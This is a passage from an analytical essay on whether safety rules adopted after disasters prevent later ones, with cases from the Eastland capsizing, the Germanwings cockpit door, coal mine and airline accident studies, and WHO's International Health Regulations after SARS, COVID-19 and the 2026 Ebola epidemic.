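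Workers also laid between 30 and nearly 60 tons of concrete on two of the decks in the spring of 1915 to strengthen rotting wood. The boats and rafts added in July weighed only 10 to 14 tons, but they went on the top deck, where each ton reduces a ship's stability more, so they probably made an already unstable ship worse. Whether the ship would have capsized on 24 July without them is uncertain, and gCaptain's "very likely" is stronger than this evidence supports.

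The way the rules set lifeboat requirements probably mattered as much as the weight of the boats. In April 1912 federal inspectors began basing the required lifeboat space on a ship's number of passengers instead of its tonnage. The change reduced the *Eastland*'s limit from 2,200 passengers to 2,000 for the 1913 season. Congress then passed the Seamen's Act, which, according to the reference publisher EBSCO, required lifeboat seats for 75% of passengers.

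The Act would not take effect until November 1915, but the *Eastland*'s owners expected it to lower their limit further. They added the boats early, and an inspector raised the limit to 2,500 passengers. At 65 kilograms each, 500 extra people would weigh over 30 tons, more than twice as much as the new boats. The added boats let the owners sell more tickets, and no rule required them to check whether the ship could safely carry the boats and the people together.

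In December 1913 the vice president of a Great Lakes steamer company had warned senators that the bill would make ships top-heavy and probably cause one to capsize. The senators had some reason to be sceptical, since his company would have to pay for the lifeboats. But they could have asked for an inclining test, in which engineers move a known weight to one side of a ship and measure how far it leans.

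The federal inspectors had no power to require such tests, and one senior inspector admitted after the disaster that his staff could not do the calculations. Chicago began testing large steamers within two weeks. In the first test, crews moved 7,500 100-pound sandbags to one side of the *Christopher Columbus*. The ship leaned 12 degrees, which the experts considered a success.

Across all ships, the lifeboat rules very probably did more good than harm. Too few boats can kill people on any ship that sinks slowly enough for them to escape, while extra boats are a serious danger mainly on ships with little stability to spare. A proper estimate would count the people who escaped in boats added under the new rules and the people who died because the extra weight capsized a ship. Comparing the *Titanic*'s roughly 1,500 deaths with the *Eastland*'s 844 is not enough.

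Lawmakers could have improved the rule without that estimate by requiring a stability test, which would have kept most of the benefit and removed much of the danger. A 1917 law gave senior inspectors more control over passenger limits, but proposals for a federal board of naval architects to approve ship designs made little progress for years.

### Locked cockpit doors

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators required large passenger aircraft to have cockpit doors that resist bullets and forced entry. *Accident on 24 March 2015 at Prads-Haute-Bléone* (2016), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, describes the lock on one Airbus A320. To enter, a crew member types a code that sounds a buzzer, and a pilot opens the door. If the pilots have collapsed, an emergency code unlocks it after 15 seconds. But a pilot inside can keep the door locked with a switch that also disables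 the keypad for five minutes, and can use the switch again when the five minutes are up.

The captain of a Germanwings A320 left the cockpit during a flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf on 24 March 2015. Half a minute later, the co-pilot set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. Less than four minutes after that, the buzzer for requesting entry to the cockpit sounded. The cockpit recorder later picked up violent blows on the door, but the door held. The aircraft hit a mountain in the French Alps about ten minutes after the descent began, killing all 150 people on board.

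The rule-makers considered safety as well as security. An American team judged that the safety risks of stronger doors were small compared with the risk of intruders, and the emergency code covered a pilot falling ill. But according to BEA, a threat from inside the cockpit was "not fully considered", either at first or when regulators later refined the rules.

They had earlier cases to learn from. In 1994 a Moroccan captain deliberately flew an airliner into the ground, killing 44 people. A closer warning came in November 2013, sixteen months before the Germanwings crash. The autopilot of a Mozambican airliner was set to descend to the ground while the captain was alone in the cockpit. The recorder picked up knocking and calls from people trying to get in. The crash killed 33 people.

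Three days after the crash, European regulators recommended that airlines keep at least two authorised people in the cockpit at all times. BEA thought this could make a suicide harder, because a flight attendant could open the door and might interrupt the pilot's plan. But pilots had crashed aircraft with a colleague beside them, and the rule also lets another person into the cockpit, which could create a new security risk.

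BEA considered fingerprint locks, keys a pilot could take out of the cockpit, and moving the toilet behind the secure door. It recommended none of them, because they would weaken security or add cost, and it regarded hijacking as the greater threat. Its eleven recommendations instead concerned matters such as pilots' mental health, medical confidentiality and the loss of income pilots face if they report an illness.

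Philip Baum, the editor of an aviation security magazine, was harsher. The Independent's *Andreas Lubitz* quotes him calling the rules on cockpit access a "knee-jerk reaction to the events of 9/11" that enabled the co-pilot's crime. The door kept the captain out, but it's less clear that an open door would have saved the flight. In 1999 an EgyptAir captain got back into the cockpit and tried to pull the aircraft out of a dive while the relief co-pilot kept pushing the nose down, and all 217 people on board died.

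Nobody can count the hijackings that locked doors prevented, so estimates of their benefit depend heavily on judgment. Stewart and Mueller, as reported in Boing Boing's *Using cost-benefit to evaluate aviation security* (2008), calculated that the doors reduced risk by 16.67% for $40 million, and armed air marshals by 1.67% for $900 million a year. The figure for the doors is one-sixth, which looks more like an assumption than a measurement, but even if it were several times too high, the doors would still be much better value than the marshals. *Aviation Resilience to Terrorist Hijackings* estimates that all the existing measures together cut hijackers' chance of success by over 88%, assuming they reach the airport undetected, but that figure doesn't isolate the doors' contribution.

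The Mozambican and Germanwings crashes killed 183 people, and the attacks of September 2001 killed almost 3,000. Even if everyone on both flights would have survived without locked doors, the doors would be expected to save more lives than were lost if they cut the chance of another attack on the scale of 2001 by more than about 6 percentage points. They probably did, although passengers' greater readiness to fight hijackers after 2001 may account for some of the reduction. Regulators could keep the locked doors without letting a pilot be alone behind them, and airlines in many countries already kept a second person in the cockpit before 2015.

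## How often the next failure is a new kind

A rule written to prevent a repeat of the last accident is most useful where accidents tend to have the same cause. Fixing a cause behind nine accidents in ten would prevent most of them, but fixing one cause achieves very little when every accident has a different one.

### A simple model of narrow rules

A small model can illustrate this with numbers, but it does not describe any real industry. Each type of failure occurs at a fixed rate, and type i accounts for a share pᵢ of all accidents. After an accident, the government adopts a rule that prevents a fraction r of accidents of that type and has no effect on the others.

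The next accident is of type i with probability pᵢ, and the rule that follows it then cuts the total by r × pᵢ. Averaging over all the types gives:

Expected cut in accidents = r × (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

The sum in brackets is also the chance that two accidents picked at random are of the same type. The table assumes that each rule removes 80% of the accidents it targets.

| Failure types | Sum of squared shares | Expected cut from one rule |
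|---|---|---|
| Two, with shares of 90% and 10% | 0.82 | About 66% |
| One with a 50% share and fifty with 1% each | 0.255 | About 20% |
| Ten equal types | 0.10 | 8% |
| A hundred equal types | 0.01 | 0.8% |

Better drafting hardly helps in the last case, since even a perfect rule would cut accidents by only 1%. But the second row shows that an industry can have dozens of rare failure types and still gain a lot from narrow rules, as long as one type is common.

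The effects of narrow rules also accumulate. Suppose an industry starts with ten accidents a decade, and the first accident of each type leads to a rule. With ten equal types, the accident rate would fall by about half in ten years, on average. With a hundred equal types, it would fall by less than 8%, because most types would not yet have caused an accident. An industry with many small accidents can make steady progress this way. The method is much worse for nuclear power, where each accident might mean losing a town.

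The number of types of failure depends partly on the rule, because causes that the same measure protects against can be counted as one type. If a rule moves a plant's generators to higher ground, for example, then a tsunami, a swollen river and a burst pipe all count as the same type of accident.

### Why successful rules make accidents look new

In a second example, an industry has three types of failure, which cause six, three and one accidents a decade. New rules prevent 90% of the accidents from the first two types and none of those from the third.

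| | Before the rules | After the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 0.6 |
| Type B | 3 | 0.3 |
| Type C | 1 | 1 |
| Total per decade | 10 | 1.9 |
| Type C's share | 10% | About 53% |

Accidents have fallen by 81%, and most of the remaining ones are of the type that the rules did not cover. A new kind of disaster can therefore be a sign that earlier rules worked, though someone who followed only the news might conclude that they were useless.

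It can also mean that a danger is growing. If types A and B had stayed at six and three accidents while type C rose from one to ten, type C's share would again be about 53%, but the total would have nearly doubled. To tell the two situations apart, a regulator has to look at the number of accidents of each type, adjusted for the industry's growth.

In *Lessons from the Financial 'Accident'*, an article for aviation safety specialists, Sparrow (2009) claims that in mature regulatory systems "all catastrophic failures are novel". After the 2008 crash, people asked whether anyone had learned from the American savings and loan crisis. Sparrow's answer was that regulators had learned how to prevent another crisis of that kind. Investigators study each disaster and regulators remove its causes, until the remaining risks are hard to imagine and often come from interactions among several systems.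 Further progress then depends on studying precursors, the minor events that happen well before a disaster.

The model supports a weaker version of this claim, since nearly half of the remaining accidents in the example belong to the two old types. Aviation has some of the most mature safety rules of any industry, yet the Germanwings crash closely resembled the earlier Mozambican crash. Calling a system immature because its failures repeat would make the claim true by definition.

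Some evidence from American airlines fits the weaker version. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) found that the causes of accidents and lesser incidents became more varied between 1983 and 1997. Perhaps airlines had fixed the simple causes, for example by no longer flying into thunderstorms. But Haunschild and Sullivan also suggest that aircraft had become more complex, that the growing number of rules had itself created problems, or that investigators had become more willing to look for several causes, in which case the accidents themselves may not have changed.

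The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that federal requirements had kept American gas pipeline failures from corrosion and from defective pipes or welds at a low rate. It found no evidence that the requirements had done the same for pipeline incidents overall.

### Estimating the chance of an unseen type

The model assumes that someone has a full list of failure types, which regulators never have. They can still estimate how much is missing from the list they do have. The statistician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom Good had worked on wartime code-breaking. The Good-Turing estimate is:

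Chance that the next accident is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once ÷ all accidents so far

Imagine a railway with 40 recorded accidents. Broken rails caused 12, signalling errors 9, vehicles on level crossings 8 and brake failures 5. The other six each had a cause that appears only once, such as a landslide or a fallen tree. The estimated chance that the next accident will have a new kind of cause is 6 ÷ 40, or 15%.

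Suppose any one of the 40 accidents on the list had been the latest. Its cause would have been new to the railway only if none of the other 39 shared it, which is true of six of the 40. This suggests a 15% chance that the next accident will have a new cause, but with so few accidents, the estimate could easily be off by five or ten percentage points.

The estimate also depends on how finely people sort the accidents. If the railway counted the landslide and the fallen tree as one type, "obstacles on the line", only four types would appear exactly once, and the estimate would fall to 10%. The estimate is even less reliable when the record is very short. The three best-known nuclear power plant accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, had different causes, so the formula gives 3 ÷ 3, a 100% chance that the next accident will be a new kind. A repeat is possible, but three cases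 are too few to show how likely it is.

The method also assumes that future accidents will come from the same mix as past ones, but successful rules change that mix. If the railway prevented 90% of the accidents of every type on its list, the chance that the next accident would be of an unseen type would rise from 15% to about 64%, even though such accidents would be no more frequent than before.

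The estimate fails most seriously when the technology changes. Suppose the railway replaces its diesel trains with battery ones. Its records contain no battery fires, and on the first day of the new service the estimate is still 15%. The true figure might be several times higher, but engineers would have to study the batteries to find out, because no amount of data from the diesel trains could show it.

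Even familiar technology can fail in an unfamiliar way as it ages. In 1988 a large section of the roof tore off a 19-year-old Boeing 737 in flight over Hawaii. In *Anatomy of a Disaster*, Downer (2010) uses the case to challenge the belief that every failure results from human error and is foreseeable in principle. Downer calls the exceptions "epistemic accidents".

Downer (2016) adds that doubts about calculated reliability are justified for nuclear plants, even though such calculations seem accurate for aircraft. The difference is probably partly because airlines make millions of flights a year in similar aircraft, so an unexpected weakness has many chances to show up, while there are only a few hundred power reactors.

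### What accident records show about learning

Another assumption of the model is that people respond to an accident with a measure that works. Several researchers have used accident records to test whether organisations become safer after a failure.

Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, examined fatal accidents in American coal mines from 1983 to 2006. Brigham Young University (BYU), where Madsen taught, reports that the data covered 938 fatal accidents and 20,864 mines. The main results were:

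| Earlier event | Change in the chance of a fatal accident | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% lower | Two years, then fading to nothing after about five |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7% lower | One year |
| Fatal accident at any American mine | 2.5 to 3% lower | Stronger after three or four years, then fading |

The first figure probably depends on few events. An average mine has a fatal accident about once every 250 years. If every mine had that average risk, only seven or eight of the 938 accidents would have been followed by another at the same mine within two years, even if the mines had learned nothing. Some mines are much more dangerous than the average, so the real number was probably higher, though still small. Madsen suggests that staff turnover of 37% a year helps explain the forgetting, much as newcomers helped explain the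 decline in flood insurance.

The 2.5% fall in the last row may matter more than the 85% fall. The industry had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% fall across all mines would prevent about one a year. An 85% fall at a single average mine would prevent less than a hundredth of an accident over two years. According to BYU, the delayed improvement at other mines probably came from stricter regulation, which is some evidence that rules written after accidents save lives. But the figures combine fatal accidents of every cause, so we can't tell from them whether the rules prevented only repeats of past accidents.

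Haunschild and Sullivan came closer to answering that question. They studied 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 American airlines. Two people read the official reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and birds. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured how varied the causes were:

Diversity = –(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Each p is the share of an accident's causes in one category. An accident with a single cause scores 0, and one with four causes from different categories scores 1.39.

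Airlines whose accidents and incidents over the previous three years had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. This held after controlling for each airline's size, age and profits, and for the number and severity of its earlier events. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes across events was associated with about 1.7 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of about four.

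An airline executive told the researchers how this might work. One of the airline's pilots had taken off without de-icing the aircraft, and the ice caused an accident. Within a year, a maintenance crew forgot to replace covers on two engines, which lost their oil in flight. The two cases seemed unrelated until the airline found that both the pilot and the crew had been hurrying to keep flights on time. If both accidents had involved ice, the airline might only have made its de-icing rule stricter.

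The study also tested directly whether errors of one kind led to fewer errors of the same kind. They did only when the event had a single cause. After more complicated accidents, the same causes were no less likely to recur. This counts against the model's assumption that people know best how to prevent failures that have happened before. The largest airlines did not benefit from varied experience and seemed to learn more from the industry as a whole.

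Madsen later studied rocket launches with Vinit Desai. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that they analysed more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they kept an estimated 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. These percentages come from a statistical model in which the effect of past launches can fade over time, rather than from a direct test of what engineers remembered.

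The space shuttle program shows why success may teach so little. *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010) describes how insulating foam came off the shuttle Atlantis in 2002 and damaged one of its booster rockets. The mission succeeded, and NASA investigated very little. Foam then destroyed Columbia in early 2003, and investigators recommended 29 changes. This type of failure had not caused a disaster before, but it had already appeared as a near miss.

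### A flaw in the usual method

Later work casts doubt on some of these findings. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* tests a common method, in which researchers use an organisation's running totals of successes and failures to predict whether its next attempt will fail. The test used simulated data in which each of 1,000 attempts had a 1% chance of failure, whatever had happened before. Although these data included no learning, the method usually found statistically significant learning from failure.

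Part of the problem is how the totals grow. Between an organisation's second failure and its third, for example, there is a run of successes that always ends with a failure. Failure in each run therefore comes only after successes have accumulated, so past successes appear to raise the risk of failure. The method can then fit the whole record only if past failures appear to lower that risk.

The same paper tried the method on about 42,000 real liver transplants in the United States. Past deaths again appeared to make later operations safer, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. The paper also analyzed a larger set of about 112,000 transplants with a different method, which looked only at the hospital's previous operation. If that patient had died within a day, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 0.7 percentage points higher, compared with a normal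 risk of about 1%. This is the opposite of what learning would produce, although a hospital going through a bad period could produce the same pattern.

The paper lists the rocket and airline studies among those with similar methods, but does not claim to refute them. The rocket study is more vulnerable to the criticism because it used running totals of successes and failures. A separate Aerospace Corporation analysis of more than 800 launches gives it some support, finding that rockets become more reliable as engineers find and correct defects, but does not show whether engineers learned more from failures than from successes. The flaw casts more doubt on the airline study's finding that airlines improve with the number of accidents they have had than on its finding about varied causes.

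### Whether lessons carry over to other causes

Even if organisations learn, concentrating on one cause may take attention away from others. *Driven to Distraction* (Park, Lehman and Ramanujam, 2023) studied reports from American natural gas pipeline operators between 2002 and 2012. After failures due to human error, operators had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. Park and colleagues argue that human error attracts so much attention that operators have less for other causes. This may be one reason good results on particular pipeline faults did not clearly improve the overall record.

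In *All failures are not made equal*, Angeli, Meeus and Metz (2021) studied medical device companies that had recalled products between 2009 and 2018. Companies learned from both serious and minor recalls, but what they learned helped to prevent only recalls of the same severity. The study grouped recalls by severity rather than cause, so it is only indirect evidence about failure types. It does suggest that fixing small problems will not automatically prevent large ones.

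These side effects can matter as much as the rule's direct effect. In the model with ten equal types, a rule that removes 80% of one type cuts all accidents by 8%. If the rule also makes each of the other nine types 5% more common, the cut shrinks to 3.5%, and if it makes them about 9% more common, the benefit disappears. If the lesson instead makes each of the other types 5% less common, an effect similar in kind to the one at the airline that stopped rushing its crews, the cut grows to 12.5%.

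An organisation can learn about a type of failure before it has such an accident itself. *My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025) found that American freight railways between 1975 and 2001 learned more from other companies' accidents than from their own, mostly through outside investigators' recommendations and regulation. An agency that investigates all railways may already be familiar with a failure that is new to one of them. A review of the wider research, *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors*, finds that opportunities to learn come mostly from information about earlier failures and near misses, including other people's.

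That advantage is smaller for the disasters behind most international rules. Investigators could compare about 90 American airline accidents and incidents a year, while decades can pass between reactor meltdowns. With so few cases, an international body would need to collect reports of near misses to see a comparable variety of causes.

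## SARS and the attempt to cover every health threat

After the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, agreed on the International Health Regulations of 2005. They deliberately made the rules broad enough to cover almost any health threat that might cross a border, because nobody can write a rule for a specific disease that doctors have not yet seen.

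### A list that kept shrinking

WHO's first regulations, adopted in 1951, covered six diseases: cholera, plague, yellow fever, smallpox, relapsing fever and typhus. By 1981 only the first three remained, according to *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective*. Governments had to report cases of these diseases, but not of Ebola or AIDS. Baker and Fidler (2006) add in *Global Public Health Surveillance under New International Health Regulations* that WHO could use only the information governments gave it.

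Governments often failed to report even the listed diseases. David Heymann, who led WHO's work on infectious diseases during SARS, told the ESWI pandemic preparedness summit in 2022 that some governments had wanted to avoid sanctions that would damage their economies. Their fear was reasonable. A 1994 plague outbreak in the Indian city of Surat killed about 50 people, but other countries' restrictions on trade and travel cost India more than a billion dollars.

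WHO began revising the regulations in 1995. It first considered asking countries to report sets of symptoms, such as fever with bleeding, but dropped the idea after a trial in about twenty countries. It then developed general criteria for any event of international concern. Progress was slow until SARS, which pushed governments to act, according to *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009*. This fits Balleisen's finding that crises tend to produce significant reform when proposals already exist. Without the earlier work, governments might have just added SARS to the list of diseases that countries had to report.

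### What SARS exposed

SARS, or severe acute respiratory syndrome, is a pneumonia caused by a coronavirus that was new to medicine. The first known patient fell ill in Guangdong, in southern China, in November 2002. China reported 305 cases and five deaths to WHO on 11 February 2003, after rumours had spread by email and online. Ten days later, an infected doctor from Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, and other guests carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. About 8,100 people caught SARS and 774 died before the epidemic ended in July.

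China's delay broke no international rule, because SARS was not on the list of diseases that governments had to report. The 2005 regulations closed this gap. Under Article 6, a government must assess events on its territory and notify WHO within 24 hours of finding that one may be an international emergency. The regulations define disease as any harmful illness or medical condition "irrespective of origin or source". This definition includes poisoning and radiation sickness. If a notice concerns a nuclear accident, WHO must pass it to the IAEA.

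The rumours about Guangdong came before the official report. Articles 9 and 10 let WHO use unofficial reports, but it must first ask the government concerned to verify them. The government then has 24 hours to reply and provide the information it has. ASIL's *International Health Regulations*, a legal commentary, notes that this strengthens WHO's position when a government keeps a serious threat secret, as happened early in the SARS epidemic.

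WHO also lacked clear legal authority for some of its own actions in 2003. It issued a global alert and advised travellers to avoid places such as Hong Kong and Toronto, and Canada objected strongly. Article 12 now lets the director-general declare a "public health emergency of international concern", which is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general consults the affected country and a committee of outside experts, but can declare an emergency even if the country disagrees. WHO's emergency recommendations are not binding and expire after three months unless it extends them.

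### An unknown pneumonia, question by question

Annex 2 of the regulations helps a government decide whether to notify WHO. Four diseases always require notification: smallpox, polio caused by wild viruses, influenza caused by a new subtype, and SARS. For other events, the government works through 11 questions grouped under four criteria, and must notify WHO if the event meets any two.

Suppose a large city with an international airport finds 27 people with pneumonia in one month. Seven are seriously ill, tests for the usual causes are negative, and many of the patients worked at the same food market. The case is invented, but Wuhan's health commission announced similar numbers on 31 December 2019. The questions are shortened from WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024).

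| Criterion | Question | Answer for the 27 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Serious impact | 1. Are there many cases or deaths for this place and time? | Unclear, since pneumonia is common in winter |
| | 2. Could the impact on public health be high? | Yes, if the unknown cause is infectious |
| | 3. Does the country need outside help? | No, it has good laboratories |
| Unusual or unexpected | 4. Is the event unusual? | Yes, the cause is unknown |
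| | 5. Is it unexpected, such as a disease new to the country? | Unclear until someone identifies the cause |
| International spread | 6. Is there a link to similar events abroad? | None known |
| | 7. Does anything suggest that it could cross a border? | Possibly, if patients met travellers |
| Travel or trade restrictions | 8. Have similar events led to restrictions before? | Yes, SARS did |
| | 9. Could exported or imported goods be the source? | Possibly, but there is no evidence yet |
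| | 10. Is there an international gathering or heavy tourism? | No |
| | 11. Have foreign officials or media asked about it? | Not yet |

One yes is enough to meet a criterion, so the government must notify WHO by the time it reaches question 4. Even if it wanted to stay silent and argued that 27 cases are not serious, it would still have to notify, because the event is unusual and SARS led to travel restrictions. Question 8 makes Annex 2 more sensitive to threats that resemble past ones, but it would be less useful for a threat with no precedent.

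The weak point is that the 24 hours begin only when the government has assessed the event, and Article 6 does not limit how long that may take. Annex 1 calls only for countries to have the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. Several countries, including India, Russia and the United States, proposed a 48-hour limit in Article 6 itself (WHO, 2023), but the final text left it out.

### Influenza, Ebola and COVID-19

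The regulations came into force in June 2007. Margaret Chan, then WHO's director-general, called SARS "a wake-up call" and said the greatest threat was now an influenza pandemic, according to Infection Control Today. An influenza pandemic began within two years. The table compares it with two later emergencies. The date of the first signal in each case depends on what counts as a signal.

| Epidemic | First signal | WHO learns of it | Emergency declared | Days between the last two |
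|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza, 2009 | March: respiratory illness in a Mexican village | 12 April | 25 April | 13 |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | 24 January: a Guinean health post reports unexplained deaths | 23 March | 8 August | 138 |
| COVID-19 | 27 December 2019: a Wuhan doctor reports unusual pneumonias | 31 December | 30 January 2020 | 30 |

In 2009 the system worked fairly quickly. The United States reported the new influenza virus on 18 April, and WHO declared an emergency a week later. A review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg reported in 2011 that the regulations had helped, but that the world was "ill-prepared to respond to a severe influenza pandemic". It also regretted the lack of enforceable sanctions. The virus proved milder than many had feared, and critics accused WHO of exaggerating the danger. That criticism may have made WHO more cautious in 2014.

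The Ebola delay was much worse. In July 2015 an independent panel chaired by Barbara Stocking found no justification for how long WHO had taken to declare an emergency. It also found that nearly a quarter of member states had imposed travel bans or other measures that WHO had not recommended. A second review, in 2016, blamed countries' failure to implement the regulations more than the text.

In the COVID-19 outbreak, WHO asked China about the Wuhan cases on 1 January 2020 and received information on 44 of them on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree on whether to recommend declaring an emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Ellen Johnson Sirleaf and Helen Clark, concluded in 2021 that WHO could have declared one by 22 January, eight days earlier than it did. The panel also found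 that many governments wasted February waiting to see what would happen. An earlier declaration might therefore have achieved little by itself.

### What went wrong if the scope was broad enough?

The regulations covered all three epidemics, as their broad scope was meant to ensure. Governments must always report new influenza subtypes and must always work through Annex 2 for Ebola. They also had to work through it for COVID-19 when it was still a pneumonia of unknown cause. Unlike with SARS in 2003, China could not say in 2020 that no rule applied to COVID-19.

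The regulations are designed for events, which limits their scope. *An Awkward Fit* describes how international health rules have focused since the nineteenth century on stopping particular germs at borders, an approach poorly suited to antibiotic resistance. Under Annex 2, a new kind of resistance can count as evidence that an event is serious. But resistance usually increases gradually in many countries at once, so there may never be a day when a government clearly has to notify WHO.

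Failures of compliance are easier to find, such as China's late reply and the travel bans of 2014. The bans probably did lasting harm, because a government that expects them has a reason to delay its next report, as governments had under the old regulations.

Guinea's problem in early 2014 was mainly capacity. Its clinics had no experience with Ebola, and a French laboratory had to confirm the virus. The regulations require every country to develop the ability to detect and respond to disease, but they did not specify who should pay, which ASIL calls "an unfunded mandate". Only about 10% of the countries that answered a WHO survey for Fineberg's committee had fully established the required capacities. Money and laboratories are also not enough on their own. The 2019 Global Health Security Index rated the United States the best prepared country in the world, and more than a million Americans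 later died of COVID-19.

WHO's limited authority also mattered, though less in 2014 than in 2020. In 2014 the director-general could have declared an emergency months earlier but did not. In 2020 WHO could not send investigators to Wuhan without China's permission or make other governments follow its advice. A broader list of diseases would not have solved either problem.

### The amendments of 2025

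WHO's members adopted amendments to the regulations in June 2024, and these took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025. Governments can opt out of such changes. The United States and a few other countries rejected the amendments, mostly on grounds of national sovereignty, according to South Centre (2025), a research body for developing countries.

Some of the changes clearly respond to COVID-19. Annex 2 now mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown or new cause. This adds little, since an unknown pneumonia already had to go through the 11 questions. The amendments also create a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". When WHO called COVID-19 a pandemic in March 2020, the word had no legal effect under the regulations. The new category applies only to communicable diseases that are spreading widely, or are likely to, and that threaten to overwhelm health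 systems and disrupt society, so it would not cover a chemical leak, however many countries it affected.

Other changes would help with a wider range of threats:

- Each country must name an authority to coordinate the regulations at home.
- A government that lacks the information to complete Annex 2 "should" keep WHO informed, where previously it "may" do so.
- If a country refuses WHO's offer to work together on a serious risk, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries, instead of merely being allowed to.
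- WHO must work to remove barriers to health products in any international emergency. These include antidotes and decontamination products as well as vaccines.

The amendments also address the lack of money. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* notes that supporters of the regulations had long wanted a mechanism to fund the work in poorer countries. The amendments create one, but its task is to coordinate funding, and no country has to contribute a fixed amount.

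An Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo soon tested the amended regulations. WHO heard of an unknown illness in the north-eastern province of Ituri on 5 May 2026. The government confirmed Ebola on 15 May, and WHO declared an emergency two days later. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said in a speech on 20 May that this was the first time a director-general had declared an emergency before convening the emergency committee (WHO, 2026). The declaration came 12 days after the first alert, compared with 138 days in 2014. The 2005 text already allowed a declaration before the committee met if the affected countries agreed, so WHO seems to have learned from 2014 without needing a new rule.

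But the virus had probably been spreading since February. allAfrica's *Congo's Ebola Epidemic May Have Gone Undetected for Months* (2026) reports that doctors had mistaken early cases for malaria and typhus, and that a Red Cross report described widespread fear after a series of deaths from 30 March. WHO (2026) counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths by 17 November. Late detection does not explain the whole toll, because fighting in Ituri and the movement of people around its mines also made the epidemic harder to stop. A stricter deadline for notifying WHO would have made little difference while local clinics did not suspect Ebola.

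The epidemic also showed the limits of a remedy suited to the last failure. Ervebo, the vaccine tested during the West African epidemic, is licensed against the Zaire species of Ebola virus, but the 2026 epidemic involves Bundibugyo, a different species that had no approved vaccine or treatment. Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reported in August that two Bundibugyo vaccines had entered human trials and that officials were checking whether Ervebo gave some protection. WHO could use its broad regulations to recognise the emergency, but a Bundibugyo vaccine was still in development.

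### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Unlike the regulations, this separate treaty binds only countries that ratify it. Countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force.

The annex is supposed to set the terms of an exchange in which countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and participating drug companies share the resulting products. In a pandemic, these companies would offer WHO 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them, with at least half of that donated. This arrangement responds directly to COVID-19, when rich countries bought most of the early vaccine doses.

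Negotiators missed their original deadline of May 2026. At the talks that September, nearly all the regional groups that spoke called for contracts, and developing countries wanted them binding on drug companies, as Cullinan reported in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* (2026). The EU's negotiator, Americo Zampetti, had just warned that "ideological polarisation" over access to pathogens could derail the agreement, according to Cullinan's *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that after another round in November, the member states again committed to finishing the annex in time for the Assembly of May 2027.

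They have also not agreed on which pathogens to include. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, quotes a draft that covers any pathogen with the potential both to keep spreading among people and to cause a pandemic emergency. A note in the draft raises the possibility of excluding influenza viruses, which have had a separate sharing arrangement since 2011. It is unclear whether Bundibugyo virus would qualify. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) found that the epidemic was not a pandemic emergency when it began, but this does not rule the virus out, because the draft's criteria concern a pathogen's potential.

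The exchange would be useful against a new coronavirus and probably against many other infections that spread easily, but not against a toxic chemical or a radiation release. The agreement also asks countries to reduce the risk of diseases passing from animals to people. This is one of its few provisions aimed at the underlying hazard, and it could prevent an outbreak of a disease that nobody has identified yet.

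## Ways to make rules reach beyond the last failure

WHO's 2005 regulations covered a broad range of threats, but that breadth helped only after someone had noticed an outbreak and reported it. Even a rule that covers every threat works only if people learn about dangers before they cause a disaster and act on what they learn. Five existing designs are meant to make this happen: near-miss reporting, duties framed as goals, stress tests built from imagined failures, planned review, and standing bodies that can amend technical standards.

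### Reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the agency has run since April 1976.

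The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system but does not run it. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that its role as an enforcer would discourage trust in the system. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others can send reports. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots.

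Someone who breaks a safety rule and reports it can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the FAA may still record the violation. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists four conditions:

- The violation was not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
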